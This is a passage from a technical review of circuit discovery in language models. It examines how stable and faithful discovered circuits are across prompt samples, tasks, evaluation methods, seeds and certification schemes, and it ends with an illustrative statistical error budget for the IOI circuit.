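Scores fell slightly more when circuits were tested on other bands, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on average. The loss was larger in Pythia-1.4B when circuits from the two more common bands were tested on the rarer words. They scored 71.7%, compared with about 83% for circuits found on those words. The rare-word circuits lost nothing on the common words, where they scored 92.1%. They have about a fifth more edges, and Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to this difference in size. Even so, some of the extra edges seem to matter for rare words, so the circuits in this model are not fully interchangeable.

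### A shared core and edges near the cutoff

To see what the circuits have in common, Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. The edges found in all five, which they call the universal core, reached 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. In every model above 70M, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. Edges found in only one condition had an accuracy of about 0% on their own.

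The circuits therefore share a substantial core and differ in the edges around it, unlike the two parallel circuits in Wang and colleagues' hypothetical model, which are independent copies of the same mechanism. The edges that vary tend to be less important. When Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by EAP-IG score, the typical core edge was well within the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of edges in the ACDC circuit. The typical edge found in only one condition ranked between $1.1k$ and $3.3k$. Small changes in the data can easily push such edges across a cutoff.

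A further experiment seems only to repeat the finding that whole circuits transfer well. Makou and colleagues report adding each band's specific edges to the universal core. The resulting accuracy gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, and they conclude that these edges help with copying in general. But in every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, to three decimal places. Edges unique to one band would be unlikely to close the whole gap every time, so the experiment seems to have restored all of the circuit's remaining edges, including those that several bands share.

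A small advantage of 0.02 to 0.03 accuracy points, on a scale from 0 to 1, remained on the circuit's own band. Its cause is still uncertain. Makou and colleagues suspect resample ablation, because the advantage vanished under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, zero ablation reduced accuracy to less than 1%, which left almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, although it was larger in those three models, at 0.05 to 0.07.

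Another test swapped activations between prompts from different bands in the full model. In the four larger models, at least 94% of the outputs then followed the prompt that supplied the activations. The swaps took place in the last layer of two of these models and in a late layer of the other two. The residual stream may already contain the answer by that point, in which case swapping activations there would change the output regardless of how the model computed the answer.

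### Verb agreement and a task with two mechanisms

Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the model should prefer "are" to "is" even though the nearer noun is singular. They again found 75 circuits and compared the three bands whose nouns they could match for length.

Across models, the average index ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 for circuits from different bands and from 0.59 to 0.91 for circuits from the same band. Circuits were only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band, and the difference was statistically reliable only in Pythia-410M. Circuits made up of just the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were almost exactly as accurate as the full circuits. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger this time, and the transfer asymmetry was reversed in four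 of the five models.

Every agreement prompt uses the same sentence frame, so the results don't conflict with the template-specific circuits of Wu and colleagues.

We could conclude little from good transfer if the procedure could not detect two mechanisms when they exist. To test whether it could, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. The first token determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it gives a memorised answer for the last token and ignores the rest of the prompt.

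Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads disrupted the copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLPs did the reverse. Before searching for any circuits, Makou and colleagues had therefore established that the two rules relied on different parts of these six models.

Circuits from repeated draws for the same rule had an average index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. For different rules, the index was 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from circuit size alone. A circuit's accuracy fell from 99.9% on its own rule to 57.7% on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a clear split between mechanisms, but these two rules use quite different components, so it might still fail to separate two similar ways of copying.

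### When variants of a task do not transfer

Copying may also be an unusually favourable case. Rai and colleagues made several variants of each of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG and tested it on the other variants. The table counts the pairs of variants, in GPT-2 small and two larger models, by whether circuits transferred without a loss larger than the estimated noise:

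| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |

Sequence completion, which is also a copying task, is the only task in which every pair transferred in both directions. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

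Edge overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction. Even 0.45 is higher than the index between two draws from the same band in Pythia-1.4B. When Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, they warned that overlap and cross-task faithfulness can give different results, and recommended measuring cross-task faithfulness.

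A circuit that works in every condition may also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an even mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. These cross-task tests revealed a difference between the two tasks' circuits that was not visible in the mixed circuit's good scores.

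### Source-level and edge-level scores

The evaluation method can also hide edges missing from a circuit. An edge-level evaluation passes clean values only along the selected edges, while a source-level evaluation keeps all of a node's outgoing edges if at least one is selected. For example, if the circuit includes only one edge from an attention head to a later head, a source-level evaluation still lets the first head send its output to every later node.

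Makou and colleagues scored the universal core both ways:

| Model | Core, edge level | Core, source level | Difference (points) | Full circuit, edge level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-70M | 29.5% | 51.3% | 22 | 41.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 61.8% | 95.4% | 34 | 92.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 51.4% | 98.9% | 47 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 41.7% | 99.1% | 57 | 93.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12.4% | 97.4% | 85 | 87.9% |

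The core is incomplete by design, but in every model it scores higher at source level than the full circuit does at edge level. The core's edges touch 48% to 91% of the nodes in the five conditions' circuits, so the source-level test restores many edges that the core lacks, along with others that ACDC never selected.

The inflation of 22 to 85 percentage points in accuracy applies only to this core. The full circuits of the four larger models score 88% to 96% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could raise their accuracy by at most 4 to 12 points. The 85-point difference shows how badly a source-level test can fail to detect missing edges, but it is not an estimate of how much published scores are inflated.

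A source-level test does not always give a higher score than an edge-level test. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit, the extra connections lowered the score. A source-level score above 90% can therefore accompany a good or a poor edge-level score, and only an edge-level test can check a claim about particular edges.

### Equal averages with different mistakes

Two circuits can both be 90% accurate and still fail on different prompts. In the four larger models, Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 78% to 93% of cases. That sounds high, but accurate circuits agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. If the two accuracies are $a$ and $b$ and the errors are independent, the expected agreement is

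$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

For two circuits that are each 90% accurate, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. The average circuit accuracy in each of the four models gives expected values between 79% and 93%, almost exactly the range Makou and colleagues observed.

They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

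Kappa is 0 when two circuits agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands and near zero for circuits from the same band. With a kappa of 0.2, two circuits that are each 90% accurate would agree on about 86% of prompts. Each would be wrong on 10% of prompts and both would be wrong on 2.8%, so each would share about 28% of its mistakes with the other.

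Circuits from the same band agree less than circuits from different bands, which is odd. The way the examples were paired could explain this. Circuits from the same band come from different draws, and each draw has its own test prompts. If each circuit was scored on its own draw's prompts, the comparison would pair unrelated examples, and kappa would be near zero however similarly the circuits behaved. The values for different bands are more reliable, and they are also low.

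Makou and colleagues conclude that the mistakes vary from one discovery run to the next and do not follow word frequency. This supports their view that the bands have no separate mechanisms, but fits less well with their claim that circuits from different draws produce equivalent outputs. The circuits are nearly interchangeable for estimating average accuracy, but not for explaining why the model gave a particular answer.

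The disagreements may often be close calls. When a circuit from one band gives the right word a high probability on a prompt, circuits from other bands tend to do so too, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.77. Circuits could therefore do worse on similar prompts and still differ in which ones they get right. In the four larger models, every test example was answered correctly by at least one circuit.

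Low agreement on single examples also means that a circuit with high average faithfulness can be unfaithful on a subset of the prompts. For example, a circuit with 90% accuracy overall has 0% accuracy on the tenth of the prompts that it gets wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which studies pairs of faithful circuits with little overlap, argues that a circuit faithful to a whole family of prompts is faithful to any subset within the same tolerance, but this doesn't follow when faithfulness is measured as an average.

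### Prompts, discovery runs and token positions

Each draw in these experiments combined new prompts with a new discovery run. Makou and colleagues kept the discovery seed fixed, but rerunning ACDC with identical seeds still changed the edges. They reran one agreement-task circuit in each of the five models, and the edges changed in all five. The number of edges went from 31 to 27 in Pythia-70M and from 405 to 429 in Pythia-1.4B.

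Circuits with 31 and 27 edges can have a Jaccard index of at most 27/31, or 0.87. The average index between circuits from separate draws of prompts in Pythia-70M was 0.91, so in this case repeating the search on the same prompts changed the circuit more than a new draw typically did. Makou and colleagues report only the edge counts for these reruns, so the share of the variation that comes from new prompts is unknown. Running discovery several times on each set of prompts would separate the effect of new prompts from the variation between reruns.

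Some discovery runs are much more consistent. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated discovery with three seeds and different subsets of the data. At each circuit size, the three circuits had the same faithfulness, and their Jaccard index was between 0.8 and 1.0. This experiment also changed the seed and the data together, but the combined effect was small.

Three draws per condition also limit the precision of the copying results. Makou and colleagues calculate that they would need five draws on Pythia-1B to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in overlap as small as the one between bands. More draws would have taken a lot of computing time, since finding the 75 copying circuits and choosing the thresholds took about 736 GPU hours.

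The tests do not cover differences between token positions either. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions at once, so two circuits could use the same edge at different positions and still count as identical. Makou and colleagues separately calculated EAP-IG scores for each position. The distribution of shared edges' scores across positions was slightly less similar between bands than within them. This difference was statistically reliable, but they did not test whether it affects performance.

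### Training the model again

All 150 Pythia circuits come from a single trained copy of each model, so they can't show how much the training seed matters.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small transformers with two, four or eight layers 50 times per design, and GPT-2 small five times. They compared the attention patterns of each head with those of its closest match in the same layer of another trained copy of the same model. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity (where 1 means identical patterns) fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and longer prompts reduced stability further. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads more stable.

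The matching method may explain part of the pattern across layers. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, which makes a close match easier to find. More importantly, they compared attention patterns, not circuits. Two copies of a model could do the same task equally well with heads in different layers, and circuit discovery might find a faithful circuit in each.

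Studies of Pythia-14M suggest that training seeds affect where attention heads develop more than when they develop. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly the same stage of training in each copy of the model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked when and where heads that help distinguish word meanings appeared in nine copies, using 154 training checkpoints. *Position* (2026) reports that the most important of these heads appear in different layers depending on the seed.

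*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that its main findings about the parts of the induction circuit held across five starting seeds. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits through training and across model sizes, which is a different comparison from retraining one model with another seed.

The artificial two-rule task is the closest thing to a direct measurement, because its models differed only in their training seed. Six models qualified, and their circuits had an average accuracy of 99.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between models. But Makou and colleagues had selected models in which the two rules used separate components, and they chose each model's threshold partly to ensure good performance. In a seventh model that learned both rules, the memorised answers also depended on attention,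 so the same training procedure can produce different mechanisms.

There is very little direct evidence on how circuit faithfulness varies across training seeds, and none of these studies measures it for a natural-language task in a language model. The models needed to do so already exist. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) released nine new training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found that training was generally very consistent across seeds, although a few runs were outliers. Researchers could take the original and the nine new models of one size and run circuit discovery several times on each for the same task. This would show how much of the variation comes from training and how much from the search.

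## Methods that select only stable edges

Repeated discovery runs tend to agree on the most important edges and differ on those near the cutoff, so researchers can try to make circuits more stable by leaving out edges that only some runs select. Three recent methods keep only what the search selects consistently. One resamples the prompts, another varies the pruning threshold, and the third deletes prompts at random.

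### Bootstrapping the edge scores

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can change sign from one sample of prompts to another. A positive score means the edge helps the model with the task, and a negative score means it hurts. Across ten samples, 9.1% of edges changed sign in GPT-2 small on IOI, and 6.5% did in Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions. These figures leave out edges with an average score close to zero.

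To filter out such edges, they score every edge on ten bootstrap datasets and calculate the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

where $\mu_e$ is the mean of the edge's ten scores and $\sigma_e$ is their standard deviation. They keep the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold, on either the positive or the negative side.

This filter is more lenient than a 95% confidence test, even though it uses the usual multiplier of 1.96. Each of the ten scores is already an average over a whole dataset, so $\sigma_e$ already estimates the standard error. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval so narrow that, with roughly normal errors, it would contain the edge's true average effect less than half the time. Running more bootstraps would narrow the interval further without adding any data.

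Nikankin and colleagues also changed how they build a circuit from the scores. A ratio rule fills a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores, and the rest with edges chosen by absolute score. The other change is to use integer programming to search for the connected set of edges with the highest total score, instead of the usual greedy search that works backwards from the output.

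They tested all three changes on MIB, the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, which measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. Its performance score is the area under the resulting curve, so it rewards circuits that do the task well. Its distance score is the area between the curve and 1, so it rewards circuits that match the full model. The table shows the effect of adding only the bootstrap filter, on the validation prompts:

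| Model and task | Performance, greedy | Performance, with bootstrap | Distance, greedy | Distance, with bootstrap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
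| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

*Higher is better for performance, lower for distance.*

The filter improved performance in all six cases but increased the circuits' distance from the model in four. For Qwen on IOI, the distance grew elevenfold. This is possibly because the filter removes edges permanently, so even the largest circuits lack them, whereas an unfiltered circuit can grow until it contains the whole model. The filter is therefore a poor choice for researchers who look for missing parts when a circuit performs worse than the full model.

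The ratio rule on its own reduced the distance in three of the six cases, for example from 0.041 to 0.022 for GPT-2 small. Integer programming also reduced it in three cases, but only slightly, even though it found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the greedy search. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the edge scores themselves are inaccurate.

The final test on new prompts used integer programming with the bootstrap for performance, and with the ratio rule but no bootstrap for distance. Each combination beat the greedy baseline in four of six cases. In GPT-2 small, the gain in performance shrank from 0.25 on the validation prompts to 0.02 on the test prompts. The method has no formal guarantee, and these tests measured faithfulness but did not check whether the method would select the same edges on a new dataset.

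### Pruning one graph nine ways

*CIRCUS* (2026) addresses the choice of threshold. It starts from an attribution graph, which records how strongly parts of the model influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Researchers usually prune such a graph once by dropping the weaker edges. CIRCUS prunes it under several settings (nine in the main experiments) and records the share of settings under which each edge survives. The edges that survive under every setting form the consensus circuit.

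The settings must differ in more than strictness. If three thresholds keep the top 100, 200 and 300 edges, the edges common to all three are the top 100, so taking a consensus gives the same edges as using the strictest threshold alone. CIRCUS therefore uses settings that can each keep edges that another setting drops.

According to the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, the *CIRCUS* consensus circuit is 28 times smaller than the union of the circuits from all settings and keeps 86% of the full graph's influence. The advantage held for 94% of prompts in Gemma and 95% in Llama. An earlier version reported a consensus circuit about 40 times smaller than the union, which kept 81% of the influence in Gemma-2-2B (50 prompts) and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B (20 prompts).

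A circuit that keeps 86% of the influence may not have a faithfulness score of 86%. Influence here is a share of the absolute edge weights, so it doesn't distinguish edges that raise the output from edges that lower it. Suppose three edges contribute +5, +4 and −8 to the output, for a total of +1. A circuit that drops the +4 edge keeps 13/17 of the influence, or 76%, but its total is −3.

A separate experiment on 20 prompts checked the circuits by patching activations in the model itself. The nodes in the consensus circuit had a recovery score of 19.4, compared with 6.8 and 1.6 for two sets of control nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in the union. The consensus therefore contains nodes that matter, but its score is only 57% of the union's. On 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the best single setting did better than the consensus. Researchers could identify that setting only afterwards, so the consensus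 is useful mainly because they don't have to guess which setting is best.

The earlier version offers no formal guarantee against errors. The later version adds a proof that circuits become less faithful as they keep a smaller share of the influence. A low share is therefore a useful warning, but a high share does not prove that a circuit is faithful. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so an edge's survival across nine settings is no evidence that it would matter on another prompt.

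### Votes from random subsets

The most ambitious method comes from Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*. It works with any discovery method and any type of component, such as edges or neurons:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability, for example 60%.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining prompts and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
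4. Certify a component as "in" if its share of the votes is above a threshold such as 95%, and as "out" if the share of votes against it is above the same threshold. Otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the components certified as belonging to it. Since 1,000 runs can only estimate the true vote share, Anani and colleagues use a statistical test that limits the probability of any wrong decision to 0.1%. The program can score each example once and reuse the scores for every subset, so the full procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search in an image-recognition network.

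The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, each of which adds, removes or replaces one prompt. If the deletion rate is 60% and one prompt is replaced, the original was missing from 60% of the subsets, and the replacement will be too. Those subsets are the same before and after the edit, so only the other 40% can produce different votes. A component with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. With two edits, both prompts are missing from only 36% of the subsets, so the share can fall by 64 points and the majority could change.

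In general, $r$ edits can change a vote share by at most $1 - p^r$, where $p$ is the deletion rate. With a threshold of $\tau$, the majority is safe as long as

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so the largest safe number of edits, called the certified radius, is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this gives 1, as in the example.

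### A gap between the theorem and its proof

Anani and colleagues prove only that the majority vote will not change within this radius. This is weaker than their stated theorem, that the certified circuit itself will not change, because a component needs 95% of the votes to stay in the circuit.

Suppose, for example, that the search always selects a certain edge unless one particular prompt is in the data. In a dataset without that prompt, the edge gets every vote. If someone adds the prompt, it appears in 40% of the subsets, and the edge's share of the vote drops to 60%. Most subsets still select the edge, but the method now abstains and leaves it out. A single edit has therefore changed the certified circuit, even though the certified radius is 1.

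An edge is guaranteed to stay above the threshold $\tau$ after $r$ edits only if it starts at least $1 - p^r$ above it. For greater-than prompts in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.90$, which gives a certified radius of 50. With these values, even an edge that gets every vote is guaranteed to stay in the circuit only for up to 10 edits.

Large radii also require very small subsets. The GPT-2 experiments used 100 prompts for discovery, so a deletion rate of 99% leaves one prompt on average and none in 37% of cases. If the search selected no edges when it had no prompts, no edge could get more than 63% of the votes, and the certified circuit would be empty. The experiments must therefore have handled empty subsets some other way. If empty subsets were redrawn, for example, the deletions would not be independent, and the formula requires independence. Most of the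 remaining subsets contain one prompt, so at this setting the method mainly keeps edges that the search would select from almost any single prompt.

### Accuracy and size

Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits in GPT-2 small with ordinary EAP-IG circuits. They tested the two kinds of circuit on new prompts of the same kind and on altered prompts with distracting phrases. "IOI-Hard" is a version of IOI with longer prompts. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first.

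| Test prompts | Accuracy: full model | Accuracy: EAP-IG | Accuracy: certified | Edges kept: EAP-IG | Edges kept: certified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| IOI-Hard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| IOI, altered | 98% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% | 48.7% |
| IOI-Hard, altered | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30.0% | 29.7% |
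| Greater-than, altered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 0.8% |

*Each row shows the circuit size with the highest accuracy on those prompts.*

On prompts of the original kind, the only benefit is a smaller circuit, with 38% to 75% fewer edges for the same accuracy. Some of this benefit may come from tuning, since Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of deletion rate and threshold for each task and reported the best. Each row of results used only 100 test prompts, so the six-point advantage on altered IOI-Hard prompts is a difference of six prompts.

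The IOI circuit that had such high accuracy on altered prompts was much larger than the one that was most accurate on the original kind of prompt, with 48.7% of the edges rather than 12.9%.

The gains look larger for image recognition. In the network ResNet-101, the full model recognised 78% of ImageNet pictures, ordinary circuits 83% and certified circuits 95%. On pictures chosen to fool such networks, the figures were 7%, 60% and 94%. However, each circuit is specific to one class of object and is tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. These scores do not measure faithfulness to the model, because a circuit with 94% accuracy can't closely match a model with 7%.

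Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure 40 times on the same images, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.97. This shows that 1,000 subsets are enough for a stable vote, but not that new images would give the same circuit. When they ran discovery again on other image collections, certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, though results varied widely in one collection.

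Besides the proofs about replacement values, Hadad and colleagues proved for small image networks that a fixed circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's on every image in a small continuous region around given examples. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of circuits found by ordinary sampling met this standard, depending on the dataset. When the search required a proof at each step, all the resulting circuits met it, but they had slightly more components and average search times ranged from 3 to 50 minutes. The certificate of Anani and colleagues covers only the search's votes when the data changes, not how far the circuit's output can differ from the model's.

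### Stable circuits with missing parts

A search that always returned an empty circuit would be perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues' method would certify every component as outside the circuit, with the same certified radius as for a good circuit, because the radius depends only on the deletion rate and the threshold.

Selecting stable edges can turn faithful circuits into an unfaithful one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a network that outputs 1 if either of two components, A or B, is active. When both are active, either one alone reproduces the output. If half of the searches return A and the other half return B, the two kinds of circuit share no components, and their intersection always outputs 0. The voting method would give each component 50% and abstain on both.

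Real models seem to have many such alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they share only 96 edges, about twice as many as two random circuits of these sizes would share. Twenty circuits found from different random starting points, averaging 987 edges each, had 20 edges in common. When the search also penalised overlap, the number of common edges fell to 11.

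Those 11 edges did better than the example with A and B would suggest. With everything else set to zero, the model still favoured the right name on more than 90% of prompts. By contrast, the universal core found by Makou and colleagues lost most of the accuracy in their largest model. Only a faithfulness test can therefore show whether a strict intersection works.

Even a good accuracy score can be misleading here. Three of the 11 edges are enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The three-edge circuit connects only the head's value input, so nothing in the prompt controls where it attends, and it probably attends equally to every word. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would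 lower John's logit more. If so, the circuit finds the answer by counting names, which would not work on the DoubleIO prompts, where both names appear twice.

The same three edges also show how a test of single edges might discard something important. In the full model, removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Testing each edge separately would therefore classify all three as dispensable. The result is odd because the edges form a chain, and a single cut should interrupt most of what it carries. Someone should repeat the experiment before relying on this result.

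Searching for circuits that match the model more closely may improve stability more than filtering edges afterwards. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also tested edge pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. The IOI circuits averaged 320 edges and had 35 in common when they only had to favour the right name, compared with an average of 499 and 226 in common when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token.

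### Variation outside the guarantee

Edges that are stable across datasets can still depend on the settings of the search. For example, ACDC visits the heads of a layer in an arbitrary order. Changing only this order produced IOI circuits with an average of 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once for IOI in GPT-2 small, including the scoring method, the ablation, the evaluation metric and the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. Mahale then translated each circuit into a standard statement about its size and the layers where the behaviour takes place, of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time:

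| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---:|
| None | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |

Making discovery robust to the sample of prompts would hardly reduce this disagreement. But the sample matters more than the table suggests to a researcher who has already fixed the other six choices, because those choices still vary in the table. Circuit sizes range from 10 to 10,000 edges, which also explains much of the disagreement and helps keep the Jaccard index low. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed about whether the behaviour takes place mainly in early, middle or late layers.

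These guarantees also mostly don't cover new templates. Anani and colleagues report a certified radius of 9 for IOI, which covers nine added prompts with unfamiliar wording, but rewriting all 100 prompts would take 100 edits. Even within the radius, the guarantee applies to the vote on each edge, not to the circuit's score on the new wording.

A stable list of edges also does not make a circuit's score consistent from prompt to prompt. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues is fixed, but its scores on single prompts vary widely. Filtering for stability could make the variation worse. If an edge matters only when the prompt mentions a necklace, many random subsets will contain too few such prompts for the search to select that edge. The filter would then remove it, even though the circuit needs it on those prompts.

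## How much of a 13-point shortfall is noise

Nobody has measured every source of error in the IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score on the same prompts with the same code. An error budget can still show which sources matter. The one below uses the published spread over single prompts and a few invented values, labelled as illustrative, for the other sources.

The budget has three parts:

$$\text{observed shortfall} = \text{real omission} + \text{shift from the test} + \text{random error}$$

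Random error comes from the particular templates and prompts in the sample, and it shrinks as researchers add more of them. The shift comes from the choice of ablation and replacement values, and adding prompts doesn't change it. Either can be negative, so a real omission could be larger or smaller than 13 points.

### Templates, prompts and replacement values

Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for single prompts had an interquartile range of up to 50 points. If the scores were normally distributed, a 50-point range would imply a standard deviation of about 37 points, because the interquartile range of a normal distribution is 1.35 standard deviations. The average over 1,000 independent prompts would then have a standard error of 37/√1000, or about 1.2 points, so random error could hardly explain a 13-point shortfall.

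But the prompts come from only 15 templates, so they are not independent if the circuit does better on some templates than on others. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template, and $m$ the number of prompts per template. The standard error becomes

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 67 prompts per template and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the second factor is 3.8 and the standard error rises to 4.4 points. The 1,000 prompts are then about as informative as 71 independent ones. Because there are so few templates, a 95% interval extends 2.14 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so the score is 87% plus or minus 9 points.

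The shortfall would then be between 4 and 22 points. Random error alone is still an unlikely explanation, but it would become plausible if the correlation were about 0.4 or higher.

To see where the error comes from, divide the variance of each source by its own number of independent samples:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{R}$$

Here $T$ is the number of templates, $N$ the number of clean prompts and $R$ the number of corrupted prompts. The original test used about seven corrupted prompts per template for the replacement averages, so $R$ is about 105. These illustrative values are consistent with the 37 points and the correlation of 0.2:

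| Source | Standard deviation (points) | Independent samples | Contribution to SE² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Template | 14.7 | 15 | 14.4 |
| Clean prompt | 33.1 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Corrupted prompt | 20.0 | 105 | 3.8 |
| Total | | | 19.3 (SE = 4.4) |

Scores vary most across clean prompts, but this variation contributes least to the standard error because it is averaged over 1,000 prompts. Using 10,000 clean prompts would reduce the standard error only from 4.4 to 4.3. Spreading the same 1,000 across 60 templates would reduce it to 2.4.

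The template term matters only for claims about other wordings. For the circuit's score on these 15 templates only, the term drops out and the standard error is 2.2. For broader claims, 15 may overstate the number of independent templates. Two of the IOI templates differ mainly in whether the pair "went to" a place or "had a lot of fun at" it, and Wu and colleagues found that their agreement templates fell into two groups.

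### Standard errors for grouped prompts

Developers who test whole language models face the same problem, because many test questions come in groups. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a sample from a much larger imaginary pool and recommends clustered standard errors. (He is not the Miller who retested the IOI circuit.) With $s_{i,c}$ for the score on item $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar{s}$ for the overall average, the formula is

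$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Deviations within a group largely cancel in the inner sum if they are unrelated, but they add up and increase the standard error if they tend to have the same sign. A researcher doesn't have to guess the correlation to use this formula, because it comes from the data.

On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has ten versions of each mathematics problem in different languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The assumed 0.2 is therefore not extreme, though nobody has reported this correlation for IOI templates.

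The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired errors from a table with one row per test item. Circuit researchers could in principle use it by treating each template as a group.

Repeating a test with different random seeds does not replace this calculation. Mechanistic Validity's *F02 — Seed Variance* describes scoring a circuit on 20 random subsets of prompts and treating a coefficient of variation below 0.02 as negligible. In the illustrative budget, redrawing 1,000 clean prompts from the same 15 templates changes the score by about 1 point, a coefficient of variation of 0.012. The circuit would pass, even though the standard error for new templates is 4.4 points.

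### Resampling whole templates

The 87% is a ratio of averages, but the calculation so far treats it as an average of percentages for single prompts. Those percentages also have a much heavier tail than a normal distribution.

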